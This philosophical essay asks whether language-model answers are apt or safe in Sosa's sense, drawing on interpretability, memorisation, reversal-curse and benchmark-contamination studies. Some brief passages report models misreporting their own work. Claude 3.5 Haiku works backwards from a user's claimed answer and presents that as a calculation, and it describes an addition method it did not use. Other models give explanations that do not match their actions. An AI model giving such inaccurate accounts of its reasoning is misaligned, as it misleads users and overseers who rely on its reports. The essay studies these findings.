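In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps leading to a model's answer, which goes further than locating a fact. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made up of 30 million features. A feature is a pattern in the computation that often responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They then mapped which features influenced which others on a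 given prompt, and tested the map by changing the features in the original model.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have done so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it could have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. The map showed features for Texas between the question and the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depended on the intermediate step.

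But the map also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan favoured "basketball", and so did a general tendency to follow the word "sport" with the name of a sport. PRISM looks for examples with a single route, and these may be uncommon in ordinary use. In the Dallas case, at least, the swap showed that the direct route was weaker, because it wasn't enough to keep the answer at "Austin".

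These are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. It also doesn't explain why attention draws on some tokens and not others. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now two years old, and the same analysis may not be as informative for the much more capable models that followed it.

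### What the route adds to the case for aptness

The Dallas experiment suggests a way to catch cancelling errors, such as those of the model that reached "Sweden" by mistaking Tove Jansson for the author of *Pippi Longstocking*. A map of the model's features might show Jansson where Lindgren should be. If replacing the features for Jansson with those for another writer changed the answer, the tester would know that the answer depended on the mistake.

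Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to work out a calculation involving the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly, and told it what answer the user had got by hand. The model worked backwards from that answer to a value for the cosine that would produce it, and presented the result as a calculation. If the user had been right, the model's final answer would have been true, but not because the model was competent at cosines.

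Knowing how a model reached an answer also helps with the generality problem. If internal evidence shows that a model recalled a minor novelist's birthplace, the accuracy of its recalled answers is more relevant than its low accuracy on obscure people in general.

However, knowing the route doesn't establish that the answer is true, since causal tracing would probably show the same peak for a common mistake that the model had stored in training. The tester has to check the answer against the world, and has to try many questions to learn how often the route leads to true answers. Causal tracing on one wording also wouldn't reveal whether a link between "Lindgren" and "Sweden" belongs to a stored sentence that the model can only repeat.

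### Success with the wrong explanation

The evidence so far comes from inside models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) instead compares a model's behavior with its explanation of that behavior. The paper applies Sosa's distinction directly and concludes that some successes of language models are accurate without being apt.

His main model was Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. In one experiment, the model tried to speed up ten small programs by adding instructions for the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine code. In each round, it received measurements from the processor, gave a hypothesis about what was slowing the program down, and chose one of 12 changes. Each program went through ten rounds, with 20 repetitions per configuration. In the other experiment, the model adjusted hyperparameters, settings such as the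 learning rate that control how a neural network trains. It chose from 24 possible changes over ten rounds, working on one small image classifier with about 530,000 weights.

Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if the result improved, and an explanation as accurate if the measurement mentioned in it changed as predicted. For example, if the explanation was that a change would speed up a program by reducing cache misses (occasions when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory), the number of cache misses had to fall.

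With compilers, the model's actions succeeded more often than its explanations were accurate (72% versus 41%), but with hyperparameters they succeeded less often (60% versus 90%). In one round, the model correctly attributed unstable training to a change of training algorithm, but its remedy raised the error on held-out data from 0.77 to 1.17.

The hyperparameter figures come from only ten rounds, so 60% and 90% are six rounds and nine if each round counts once. The scoring of explanations is also rough, as Chacón Sartori acknowledges. A measurement may change as predicted for some other reason, or a correct explanation may concern something that the available measurements don't detect. The second problem could make the model's explanations in the compiler experiment look worse than they were.

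He treats the compiler results as luck. When the model recommends a change to reduce cache misses, and the program runs faster but cache misses stay the same, he argues that the model has succeeded without the kind of skill that would make its success apt.

A standard example in epistemology suggests that a person's judgments can be apt even when he is wrong about how he makes them. Chicken-sexers separate day-old male chicks from females. In the philosophers' version, an experienced sexer is almost always right but can't say how he does it, or he believes that he goes by sight when he really goes by smell. Even when his explanation is false, his success is hardly luck, and anyone who hired him would have good reason to expect him to be right about the next chick too. His judgments can therefore be apt and count as animal knowledge.

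Chacón Sartori discusses a similar figure, the craftsman who acts well because of long experience but can't explain what he does. He thinks language models are the reverse, because they always produce a fluent explanation that is unconnected to their action. But the sexer who credits his eyes also has an explanation unconnected to his success. A false explanation is a reason to distrust the model's account of its methods, and perhaps to deny that it has reflective knowledge, but it doesn't follow that the action succeeded by luck.

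His own explanation of the results also fits the case of the chicken-sexer better than it fits luck. He suggests that the model's actions succeed because its training text contains decades of advice about compilers, including useful heuristics. If so, the model has a stable disposition to choose changes that tend to work, which is close to what Sosa means by a competence.

It is less clear whether the model has this disposition. The sexer deserves credit because he does far better than chance, so the natural comparison is with choosing among the 12 changes at random. If most of them speed up most programs, a 72% success rate shows little skill. The improvements could also be tiny. In the example Chacón Sartori uses to illustrate luck, the best version of the program was only 1.27% faster. When he varied how many past rounds of results the model could see, the average success rate was 33%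 with five rounds and 20% with ten, far below 72%. So he may be right about some of these successes, but the reason would be that the model lacked a reliable skill, not that it explained itself badly.

The hyperparameter experiment involves two attempts, a diagnosis that aims at truth and a remedy that aims at better training. A true diagnosis may be apt even if the remedy fails, just as a doctor can know what illness a patient has without being able to cure it. The model had direct access to the relevant measurements, such as the size of the updates during training, and reading them correctly is plausibly a competence.

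### Whether a reliable heuristic is a competence

The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers is a clearer counterpart of the chicken-sexer. Lindsey and colleagues found that for 36 + 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92 while another worked out that it must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This explanation was wrong, but the answer came from a process well suited to addition. Because the researchers identified that process, we don't have to infer the model's competence from its success rate alone.

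They call these pathways heuristics, but the word covers very different things. In the addition case, both pathways respond to the numbers being added, so changing those numbers would change the answer accordingly. If such a process gives correct sums over a wide range, it should count as a competence even though it isn't the method taught in schools. Human eyesight also relies on shortcuts, such as judging distance partly by apparent size, and we still credit people with what they see.

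Completing a sentence from its wording alone is at the other extreme. GPT-2 XL gave "Canada" as the citizenship of the invented Balo Windhair, and PRISM attributed this to the wording of the prompt. The same answer would be true of any Canadian, but only by luck. Answering this way wouldn't become a competence at stating citizenship even if most of the questions happened to be about Canadians. Of the 510 CounterFact answers, 335 were flagged for their wording alone, so most of the answers that PRISM attributes to heuristics may deserve no more credit than guesses.

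The sound of a name is a harder case, because it carries information about where someone was born. Suppose a model outputs "Sweden" for every Swedish-sounding name, and this is right for 92 out of 100 people in a dictionary of Scandinavian writers. By Sosa's definition, the model seems to have a competence at stating where these people were born. In a telephone directory from Minnesota, where many families have Swedish ancestors, the same heuristic might be right for 5 out of 100. That low accuracy doesn't by itself rule out the competence, just as skidding on an icy road doesn't rule out a driver's skill.

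The stronger objection is that the heuristic treats everyone with such a name alike. Someone who believes that her lottery ticket will lose is almost certain to be right, but many philosophers deny that she knows it before the draw, because she would have the same reason to believe it about the winning ticket. Similarly, the model has the same basis for answering "Sweden" whether the question is about Astrid Lindgren or Charles Lindbergh. Part of that basis, the surname, isn't connected with Lindgren's birth, because she was born Astrid Ericsson and Lindgren was her husband's surname.

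A defender of the heuristic could reply that doctors get credit for correct diagnoses even though they also rely on signs that different patients share. But an illness normally causes its symptoms, whereas being born in Sweden didn't cause Astrid Ericsson to marry a man called Lindgren, even if it made this more likely. The model does deserve credit for knowing what sort of country such a name suggests, and the answer "probably Sweden" could have been apt. But the heuristic doesn't fully support stating as a fact that this particular writer was born there, and a model that recalled her birthplace has a better claim to credit.

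## Recited wording and learned facts

Memorisation alone is not a good reason to dismiss a model's true answer, though people sometimes treat it as one. Human memory is a competence, and if storage alone disqualified an answer, it would disqualify most of what people know.

The complaint has more force against memory of wording alone. Suppose a tourist who knows no Finnish learns by ear a Finnish sentence that gives the height of a nearby hill. She may recite it perfectly, and her success may be apt as a recitation, but she deserves no credit for stating the height of the hill. If someone asked her how high it was, in Finnish or in English, she couldn't answer.

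In verbatim memorisation, a language model stores a sentence only as a string of words. A model that has stored "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden" this way will complete the sentence correctly but may fail when a user asks which country the author came from. A model that has stored the fact can answer questions about it worded in many different ways. A model may also have learned a general procedure, such as a way of multiplying, that gives answers nobody has written down.

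Some questions call for an exact string, as when a user asks for the opening line of *Hamlet*. It is also possible to memorize a sentence and learn the fact it states. Many Americans can recite that Columbus sailed the ocean blue in 1492, and can also give the year of his voyage in plain words. So a model that has stored a sentence word for word still deserves credit for the fact, unless the sentence is all it has.

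### Training without the text

One way to find out what a model owes to a text is to train it again without that text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a formula:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S contains x] − E[M(A(S), x), where S does not contain x]

Here x is a training document and S is a random part of the training data. A is the training method, so A(S) is the model trained on S. M measures how well that model does on x, and E is an average over many choices of S and training runs. The score is the expected performance on x of models trained with x, minus that of models trained without it.

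The figures below are invented. For simplicity, M is the probability that the model correctly answers a question about Lindgren's country of birth or the product of 347 and 86, which is 29,842.

| What the developers leave out | Trained with it | Trained without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence giving Lindgren's birthplace | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Every text giving her birthplace | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
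| The worked answer to 347 × 86, for a model that can multiply | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| The worked answer to 347 × 86, for a model that can only repeat it | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Leaving out one sentence about Lindgren changes almost nothing, because many other pages give the same information, but the model may still have memorised her birthplace. Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that would exclude common knowledge, such as that Paris is a city in France, and identify rare details that a model learned from a single document. They compare this to the distinction in psychology between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge, and episodic memory, which holds particular events. They would like models to have only the first.

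Their definition concerns one document at a time, but leaving out every text about her birthplace is the more useful comparison here. The probability of "Sweden" then falls to 0.30, which is roughly what the model can get from the sound of her name. This large drop doesn't count against the model. Lindgren's birthplace is a contingent fact, meaning that it could have been otherwise, and nobody could work it out without some record of it, so recalling it has to depend on a text that states or implies it. A model that was still 98% confident without any such text would be more suspicious, because its confidence would have to come from somewhere else.

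347 × 86 is 29,842 whatever anyone has written, so a model that can multiply doesn't need to have seen this particular answer. If the model no longer gets it right when one worked example is removed from its training data, that is strong evidence against the claim that it calculated the answer. It may still deserve credit for remembering. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 rather than working it out, and remembering it is a competence. But their answer isn't enough evidence to credit them with being able to multiply.

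A small difference is harder to interpret. In the table, the difference is 0.01 both for a widely repeated fact and for a product that the model calculates. To distinguish them, a tester would have to leave out more of the training text or ask about other numbers.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the score for real documents by training 400 small models on each of three collections of text. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so roughly 100 models were trained on any given document and the other 300 were not. Oddly formatted text, such as a news item entirely in capitals, had some of the highest scores (about 0.65), while notices about share options that followed a fixed template scored about 0.04. Among news documents with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose (correlation −0.39). The models had only about 112 million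 weights, and nobody is likely to retrain a large commercial model hundreds of times.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a test that takes less computation and needs no retraining. Researchers have often counted a passage as memorised if a model that receives its opening is likely to produce the rest word for word. But a model may continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" just because John Doe is a common placeholder name. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also compute how likely the same ending is after other openings, drawn at random from the training data. They count the passage as memorised only if the ending is much more likely after its own opening than after the others.

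On 50 passages, this ratio agreed fairly well with counterfactual memorisation (correlation 0.71). In the largest OPT and Llama models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that counted as memorised under the older criterion failed the new one. Even in a collection of passages that each occur only once in the training data, around 40% had endings that were common in this sense. So a word-for-word match with a training document is weak evidence of recitation, especially when the sentence is short and ordinary.

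However, their test doesn't distinguish a stored string from a stored fact. "Sweden" is far more likely after "Astrid Lindgren was born in" than after a random opening whether a model has learned the fact or only the sentence, so telling the two apart requires changing the wording.

### Changing the words

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, so that they could ask about each fact in several ways. For example, a model that completes "*Homeland* originally aired on" with "Showtime" should also complete "*Homeland* premiered on" with "Showtime". They tested BERT and similar models, which had to choose from a list of possible answers for each relation.

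BERT-large answered 48.1% of the standard wordings correctly. Its answers to two wordings of the same question agreed 61.1% of the time. It was right under at least one wording for 65.7% of the facts, but under every wording for only 29.5%. A tester who requires one correct answer per fact would therefore credit the model with more than twice as many facts as a tester who requires every answer to be correct. The lenient standard has been common. Fierro and colleagues point out that, under a widely used protocol, a model counts as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a single sentence about it.

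Neither a single correct answer nor correct answers under every wording is quite the right standard for deciding whether a particular answer is apt. A single correct answer may be luck or recitation. Requiring success under every wording is strict when there are many wordings. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of nine wordings, with independent errors, would be right on all nine for only 39% of facts. Consistency alone also proves little. Elazar and colleagues tested a program that always gives the most common answer for a relation, and it was perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time.

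For more recent models, the best evidence comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They distinguish facts that a model has encoded from facts that it knows. A fact counts as encoded if the model, given the article up to the point where the answer appears, can either complete the sentence or answer a question. It counts as known if the model can answer four questions without the article. Two ask for one of the things the fact connects and two ask for the other, and the questions in each pair are worded differently. For every task, the model gives eight responses, and more than half of the gradable ones must be correct.

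GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without first generating intermediate text, which the researchers call thinking, they failed to meet the standard for knowing 25% to 33% of them. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. In the leading models, popularity changed encoding by only a few percentage points, but it often changed recall by more than 25. So when a current model fails to answer a question about a minor novelist, its weights may well hold the fact in some form.

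It is less clear in what form the model stores these facts. The encoding test supplies a median of 100 words from the original article, so a model could pass it with little more than a stored string. A model that could answer only with that prompt would be much like the tourist. But with thinking, models can recall many of these facts without the article, which suggests that those facts are stored in a more usable form. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. We credit a person who finds the name after some effort, and a model's answer can likewise be recall even if it follows a page of intermediate text.

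The strict definition of knowing is also no reason to deny a model credit for individual answers. If a model uses a stored fact to answer a newly worded question but fails on another wording, the failure shows that its competence has limits but doesn't make the first answer lucky.

### Turning the question round

The best-known limit of this kind is the reversal curse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. They invented celebrities who couldn't have appeared in any model's earlier training data, then trained GPT-3 further on sentences about them. For one group of facts, the description came first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and for another, the name came first. They rewrote each fact 30 times without changing the order.

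When the description had come before the name in training, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for 96.7% of new questions that supplied the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of those that supplied the name. When the name had come first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time and never gave the right name when asked for it. It also gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

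Researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent from one of these pairs, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 easily infers the second fact when the first is in the prompt, so the failure isn't caused by an inability to draw the inference.

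The 96.7% is evidence that the models hadn't only memorised strings, because the researchers had kept the wordings of the test questions out of the training data. The models had stored something they could use when the wording changed, but in only one direction. People have memories like this too. A student of Latin may be able to translate *gladius* as "sword" but not recall *gladius* when asked for the Latin for "sword". She still gets credit for the translation she can do. GPT-4 can likewise deserve credit for naming Cruise's mother, as long as nobody takes this as evidence that it could also name her son.

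*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, attributes the reversal curse mainly to the order of words in training, not to a failure to understand inverse relations. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was almost the same in both directions. But a model that answers correctly in both directions may not be using a single stored fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined two training methods that reduce the curse and found that the model's internal patterns for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, as if it had stored them separately.

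Either entry could produce apt answers, so separate storage is no obstacle to crediting a particular answer, but it matters to a tester who hopes to infer one ability from the other. The asymmetry persists in recent models, though it is much less extreme than in the GPT-3 experiment. The 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested did worse on reversed questions, but not when they only had to pick the right answer from a list. This suggests that the models often have the reverse link but fail to retrieve it.

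### Changing the numbers

Rewording is less useful for arithmetic, where a model may have memorised the solution to a particular problem. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates. They then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each problem. The steps of the solution stayed the same, so a model that had learned the procedure should do about as well on the new versions as on the original.

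Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and reported that performance fell on the new versions, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. They also added irrelevant details to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such details reduced scores by up to 65%, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

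The evidence from changed numbers has since weakened. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models with a statistical method that allows for the 50 versions of each problem not being independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

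A non-significant result doesn't prove there was no drop, especially with only 100 original problems to compare against. But the point about larger numbers matters for judging competence. Someone who multiplies two-digit numbers well but makes slips with four digits is still calculating, within a limited range, whereas someone reciting memorized answers would fail on any new numbers, even small ones.

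Długosz and colleagues didn't retest the problems with irrelevant details, and the earlier results on those problems stand, but they are poor evidence of recitation. A model that had memorised the answer to a kiwi problem would not need to subtract five. More likely, o1-mini applied a familiar procedure where it didn't belong, perhaps because details in school problems usually matter.

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and school arithmetic is no longer a demanding test for today's leading models. *LPDS* (2026) still uses the templates. It extends their lists of names and objects but keeps the original number ranges, so anyone comparing scores on its versions with GSM8K scores should check again for the effect of larger numbers.

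### The documents behind an answer

In these tests, researchers change the question and infer from the model's answers what it has stored. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, worked from the training data instead. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a given document had been missing from training. These estimates approximate the comparison in Zhang and colleagues' formula without retraining the model.

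The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest in the world, and 40 that required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For every question, they ranked the same 5 million training documents by influence and looked for the answer in the top 500.

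For the smaller model, the researchers found the answer among those 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure (one was about the year the Beinecke Library opened), which may explain why its figure for them was lower. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained answers to individual steps but ranked below the top 500.

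Text that showed how to do such problems influenced the mathematical answers. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence answers to other slope questions with different numbers, and many of them gave the formula or code that applied it. Answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. One would expect this pattern if the models recalled facts from texts that state them and solved the mathematical problems by a procedure they had learned from many examples.

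Some of the influential documents gave the answer to an English question in Spanish or Portuguese. An English answer can't be a copy of a sentence in either language, so if the estimate of their influence is right, this suggests that the model learned more than wording from these documents.

The study has several limits. The 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, and the decisive worked answers could lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because it would be odd for a model to rely on rare documents to subtract small numbers. They also left out the later round of training. They chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, so 55% and 30% are not the proportions of correct answers that came from a document stating the fact.

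### Leaked tests and unseen problems

A developer who trains a model on web text may accidentally include the questions and answers of a public benchmark. How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. For a test of birthplaces, the model has to have learned the facts somewhere, so the only worry is that it memorized the test's own wording. For a test of problem solving, a model that remembers the solutions can answer correctly without solving the problems.

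SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of the second sort. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects whose code is mostly public, and a model has to write a fix that passes automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

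The two faults make each other worse. If the checks reject some correct repairs, a model that remembers the programmers' original repair may pass while a model that works out a different, equally good one fails, so the score rewards memory over skill. But a leak doesn't show that any particular repair was recited, since a model that has seen a solution may also be able to find it unaided. Showing that the repair depended on the leak would require a comparison like the one in the last two rows of the table.

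Problems that the model can't have seen avoid this difficulty. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had managed. The scores from the two years are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

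If neither a problem nor its solution was in the model's training text, solving it rules out one kind of recall, which is retrieving the answer or a worked solution to that problem. Their absence needs checking, because unpublished problems can still reach a developer, for instance through earlier rounds of testing. No AI had solved the last problem, so there was no other model's solution to copy, though its author's solution existed. If nobody had solved the problem, there would have been no author's solution to copy either.

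A model that achieves such success may still have recalled theorems, standard methods or solutions to similar problems. That shouldn't count against it, since mathematicians rely on all of these and still get credit for their proofs. Such success also doesn't show that the model's reasoning was sound. If only the final answer is marked, the model may have made errors that cancelled out, or guessed the answer from a pattern in simple cases without being able to prove it.

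Unseen problems are good evidence of a model's competence only when the answers can be worked out. If, for example, a model had no search tool and nothing in its training data stated or implied where a minor novelist was born, a correct answer would be a reason to suspect a guess, a heuristic or a leak.

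## Testing whether a model could easily have been wrong (safety)

In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a clock that reads noon and correctly concludes that it is noon. She doesn't know that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. If she had looked a minute sooner, she would have formed a false belief in the same way. Many philosophers take such cases to show that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the believer could not easily have been wrong.

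Unlike aptness, which depends on what produced an answer, safety depends on what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. Researchers can't rerun a person's glance at a clock, but they can give a language model the same question again, or a slightly different one, as often as they like. This makes safety one of the easier conditions on knowledge to test in a machine, provided the tester can decide which runs to count.

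### How strict the condition is

Philosophers usually explain safety with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A world is close if it differs only slightly from the actual one. In 1999, before he explained knowledge in terms of aptness, Sosa proposed that a belief is safe if the person would hold it only if it were true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a belief is unsafe on this definition if there is even one close world in which the person forms it by the same method and is wrong.

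Timothy Williamson is equally strict, but he thinks that which cases count as similar depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. He therefore doesn't offer safety as a method for deciding who knows what. Duncan Pritchard's version is more lenient. It requires the belief to be true in all of the closest worlds in which the person forms it the same way, but only in most of the other nearby worlds.

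On each version, a belief can be safe even if the person could easily have formed no belief at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sees a car coming down the road. She could easily have been looking at a squirrel in a tree instead, but her belief about the car is still safe. Likewise, a model's answers aren't unsafe just because it sometimes declines to answer.

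The strict versions are hard to apply to sampling. Suppose a model gives "Sweden" a probability of 99.9% and "Norway" 0.1%. A world in which it prints "Norway" may differ from the actual one only in a random number, so it seems very close. If one such world is enough to make an answer unsafe, hardly any sampled answer is safe. Denying that improbable worlds are ever close would make it harder to explain why someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose. In practice, a tester has to tolerate some rate of error, because no finite number of runs can establish that the rate is zero.

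### Why other beliefs have to count

Paige works out 12 × 13 on a calculator. She doesn't know that it is broken and displays random numbers. It happens to display 156, and she believes it. Since 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, she isn't wrong in any world where she believes this. Her belief is therefore safe, although she was plainly lucky. In *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, Roland and Cogburn argue that safety-based accounts of knowledge therefore make knowledge of necessary truths trivial.

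Pritchard at first applied his account only to contingent truths. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, objects that the same problem affects some contingent truths too, and uses an example from Greco. Fred, who is colour-blind, looks at a frog and believes it is green. Every frog in the area is green because of how the local frogs evolved, and no other frog could easily have got there. Fred's belief is therefore true in all nearby worlds, however bad he is at telling colours apart.

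Most facts that people ask language models about are like the colour of the frog. Lindgren could have been born elsewhere, but rewording the question or sampling again won't change where she was born. Suppose a model asked for her country of birth picks one at random and prints "Sweden". Whenever it prints "Sweden" in a close case, the answer is true. In other close cases it prints "Norway" or "Peru", but these are different statements, so a condition that covers only the statement "Sweden" leaves them out, and the guess would count as safe.

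Defenders of safety have therefore widened the condition to cover other beliefs that the person could easily have formed in the same way. Pritchard's later version counts every belief formed on the same basis. Paige could easily have believed that 12 × 13 is 157, and Fred could easily have believed that something red was green, so neither has a safe belief. Williamson counts beliefs in similar propositions on similar bases. Hirvelä counts beliefs that the person could have formed through the same intellectual virtue while inquiring into the same subject.

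It is hard to say how far to widen the condition. In one of Hirvelä's examples, Sofia points at an apple in a bowl and believes it is an apple. She is right, but every other fruit in the bowl is a convincing plastic replica. If we count only cases where she is looking at something like an apple, her belief is safe, and we miss how easily she could have pointed at a plastic pear.

The opposite mistake is to count too many possible errors against a belief. Zhao's *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* discusses Sven Bernecker's example of Mia, who asks about a match in a soccer bar. A customer who knows the result tells her that it was a draw. The fans there are reliable about who won but often wrong about the score, and the customer could easily have given her a score instead. Mia could easily have formed a false belief by trusting a fan, but she still seems to know that the match was a draw.

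Zhao doubts that any way of widening the safety condition will give the right result in every case. In one case, Roger asks his friend Novak whether British intelligence secretly keeps living brains in vats. Novak is reliable on every other subject, but he wrongly believes that it does, and he says that it doesn't in order to protect the secret. Roger's belief that there are no such brains is true only because Novak's lie cancels out his error, yet Roger could not easily have gone wrong by believing what Novak told him. The condition could be widened to count the false belief that Roger might have formed about what Novak really thinks, but Zhao argues that a condition this wide would also rule out some genuine knowledge.

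A model that always confuses Lindgren with Jansson poses the same difficulty. It correctly answers where the author of *Pippi Longstocking* was born, however the question is worded, and only a question about Jansson would reveal the confusion. A tester has no formula for deciding whether that question is close enough to the original to count, but she can report the results for each kind of question separately, so that readers who would decide differently can still use them.

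### Real barns and broken thermometers

In *Apt performance and epistemic value*, Pritchard (2009) describes an archer who picks one of several targets at random and hits it with a skilful shot. Unknown to her, a force field protects every other target. She could very easily have failed, but nothing interfered with the shot she took, and it seems as much to her credit as any other good shot.

In the best-known example of this kind, a traveller drives through an area full of barn façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight led him to a true belief, so the belief seems apt. But if he had looked at any of the façades, he would have formed a false belief in the same way, so his belief isn't safe. Pritchard concludes that the traveller doesn't know he is looking at a barn, and therefore that knowledge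 requires more than apt belief.

Sosa accepts that an apt belief may be unsafe. In his 2007 book, which Pritchard quotes, he says that a performance can be apt even if the person might too easily have lost the competence or the conditions might too easily have become unsuitable. An archer who shoots in calm air gets credit for her hit even if a storm was about to break. On Sosa's view, the traveller has animal knowledge but lacks reflective knowledge.

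Kelp (2013), in *Knowledge*, argues that this reply doesn't explain the difference between the traveller and someone in ordinary surroundings. Ernie and Bert each look at a red canvas in a gallery. Ernie's case is ordinary, but the other nine canvases in Bert's gallery are white and lit to look red. Kelp thinks that Ernie knows his canvas is red and Bert doesn't. If both are small children who cannot yet reflect on their own eyesight, neither has reflective knowledge, so the lack of it can't explain why only Ernie knows. Kelp concludes that knowledge is belief that is both safe and apt.

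A language model can face a version of the barn case. Suppose a user asks which country a minor novelist was born in, and a search engine picks one of ten pages at random. Nine are spoof biographies that give the wrong country. The search engine picks the tenth, and the model reads the right country off it. The model read the page competently, so its answer seems apt, but it could have been wrong if the search engine had picked any of the other nine. The model deserves credit for its reading whether or not its answer counts as knowledge, although nobody should rely on a product that pairs it with this search engine.

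A belief can also be safe without being due to competence. Kelp retells an example of Pritchard's in which a man called Elmo checks the temperature on a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. Someone in the next room would set the thermometer to the right temperature whenever Elmo looked, so he can't easily go wrong. But he doesn't know the temperature, because his success has too little to do with his ability to read thermometers.

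Kelp points out that Elmo contributes something. He consulted a thermometer rather than a lamp-post, and he would have rejected a reading of minus twenty. Morris contributed about as much when he asked a stranger for directions, so it is hard to tell the two cases apart by how much credit each person deserves. Sosa can tell them apart because reading a thermometer is a competence that requires the situation to include a working thermometer. Elmo's thermometer doesn't work, so his true belief doesn't manifest this competence.

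The counterpart for a language model is a product whose weights contain nothing about minor novelists. The model guesses a novelist's country, and a hidden program checks the guess against a reliable database and corrects any error before the user sees it. The user always gets a true answer, even when she rewords the question or asks about another novelist. These answers are safe, but the model deserves no credit for them. A tester who saw only the product's output would get excellent results and could easily attribute them to the weights.

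### Choosing the close cases

A test for safety has to hold the method fixed, and another example in Kelp helps explain why. Oscar is sitting at his desk and believes that he is. He might easily have been in bed, dreaming that he was at his desk, and then his belief would have been false. Yet he still seems to know where he is. Kelp's explanation is that only cases in which Oscar uses the same competence should count. A sleeper can't use his eyesight, so the dream doesn't count.

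Similarly, a model's answer at the normal sampling setting isn't unsafe just because an operator might easily have turned up the randomness and the model might then have answered "Peru". The tester should keep the weights, sampling settings and tools the same and, as far as possible, the way the model reaches its answer. If the model recalls a birthplace under one wording but relies on the sound of the name under another, the second answer is poor evidence about the safety of the first. But she can't attribute every error to a change of method, since then no answer would be unsafe. She should decide what to hold fixed before she sees the results.

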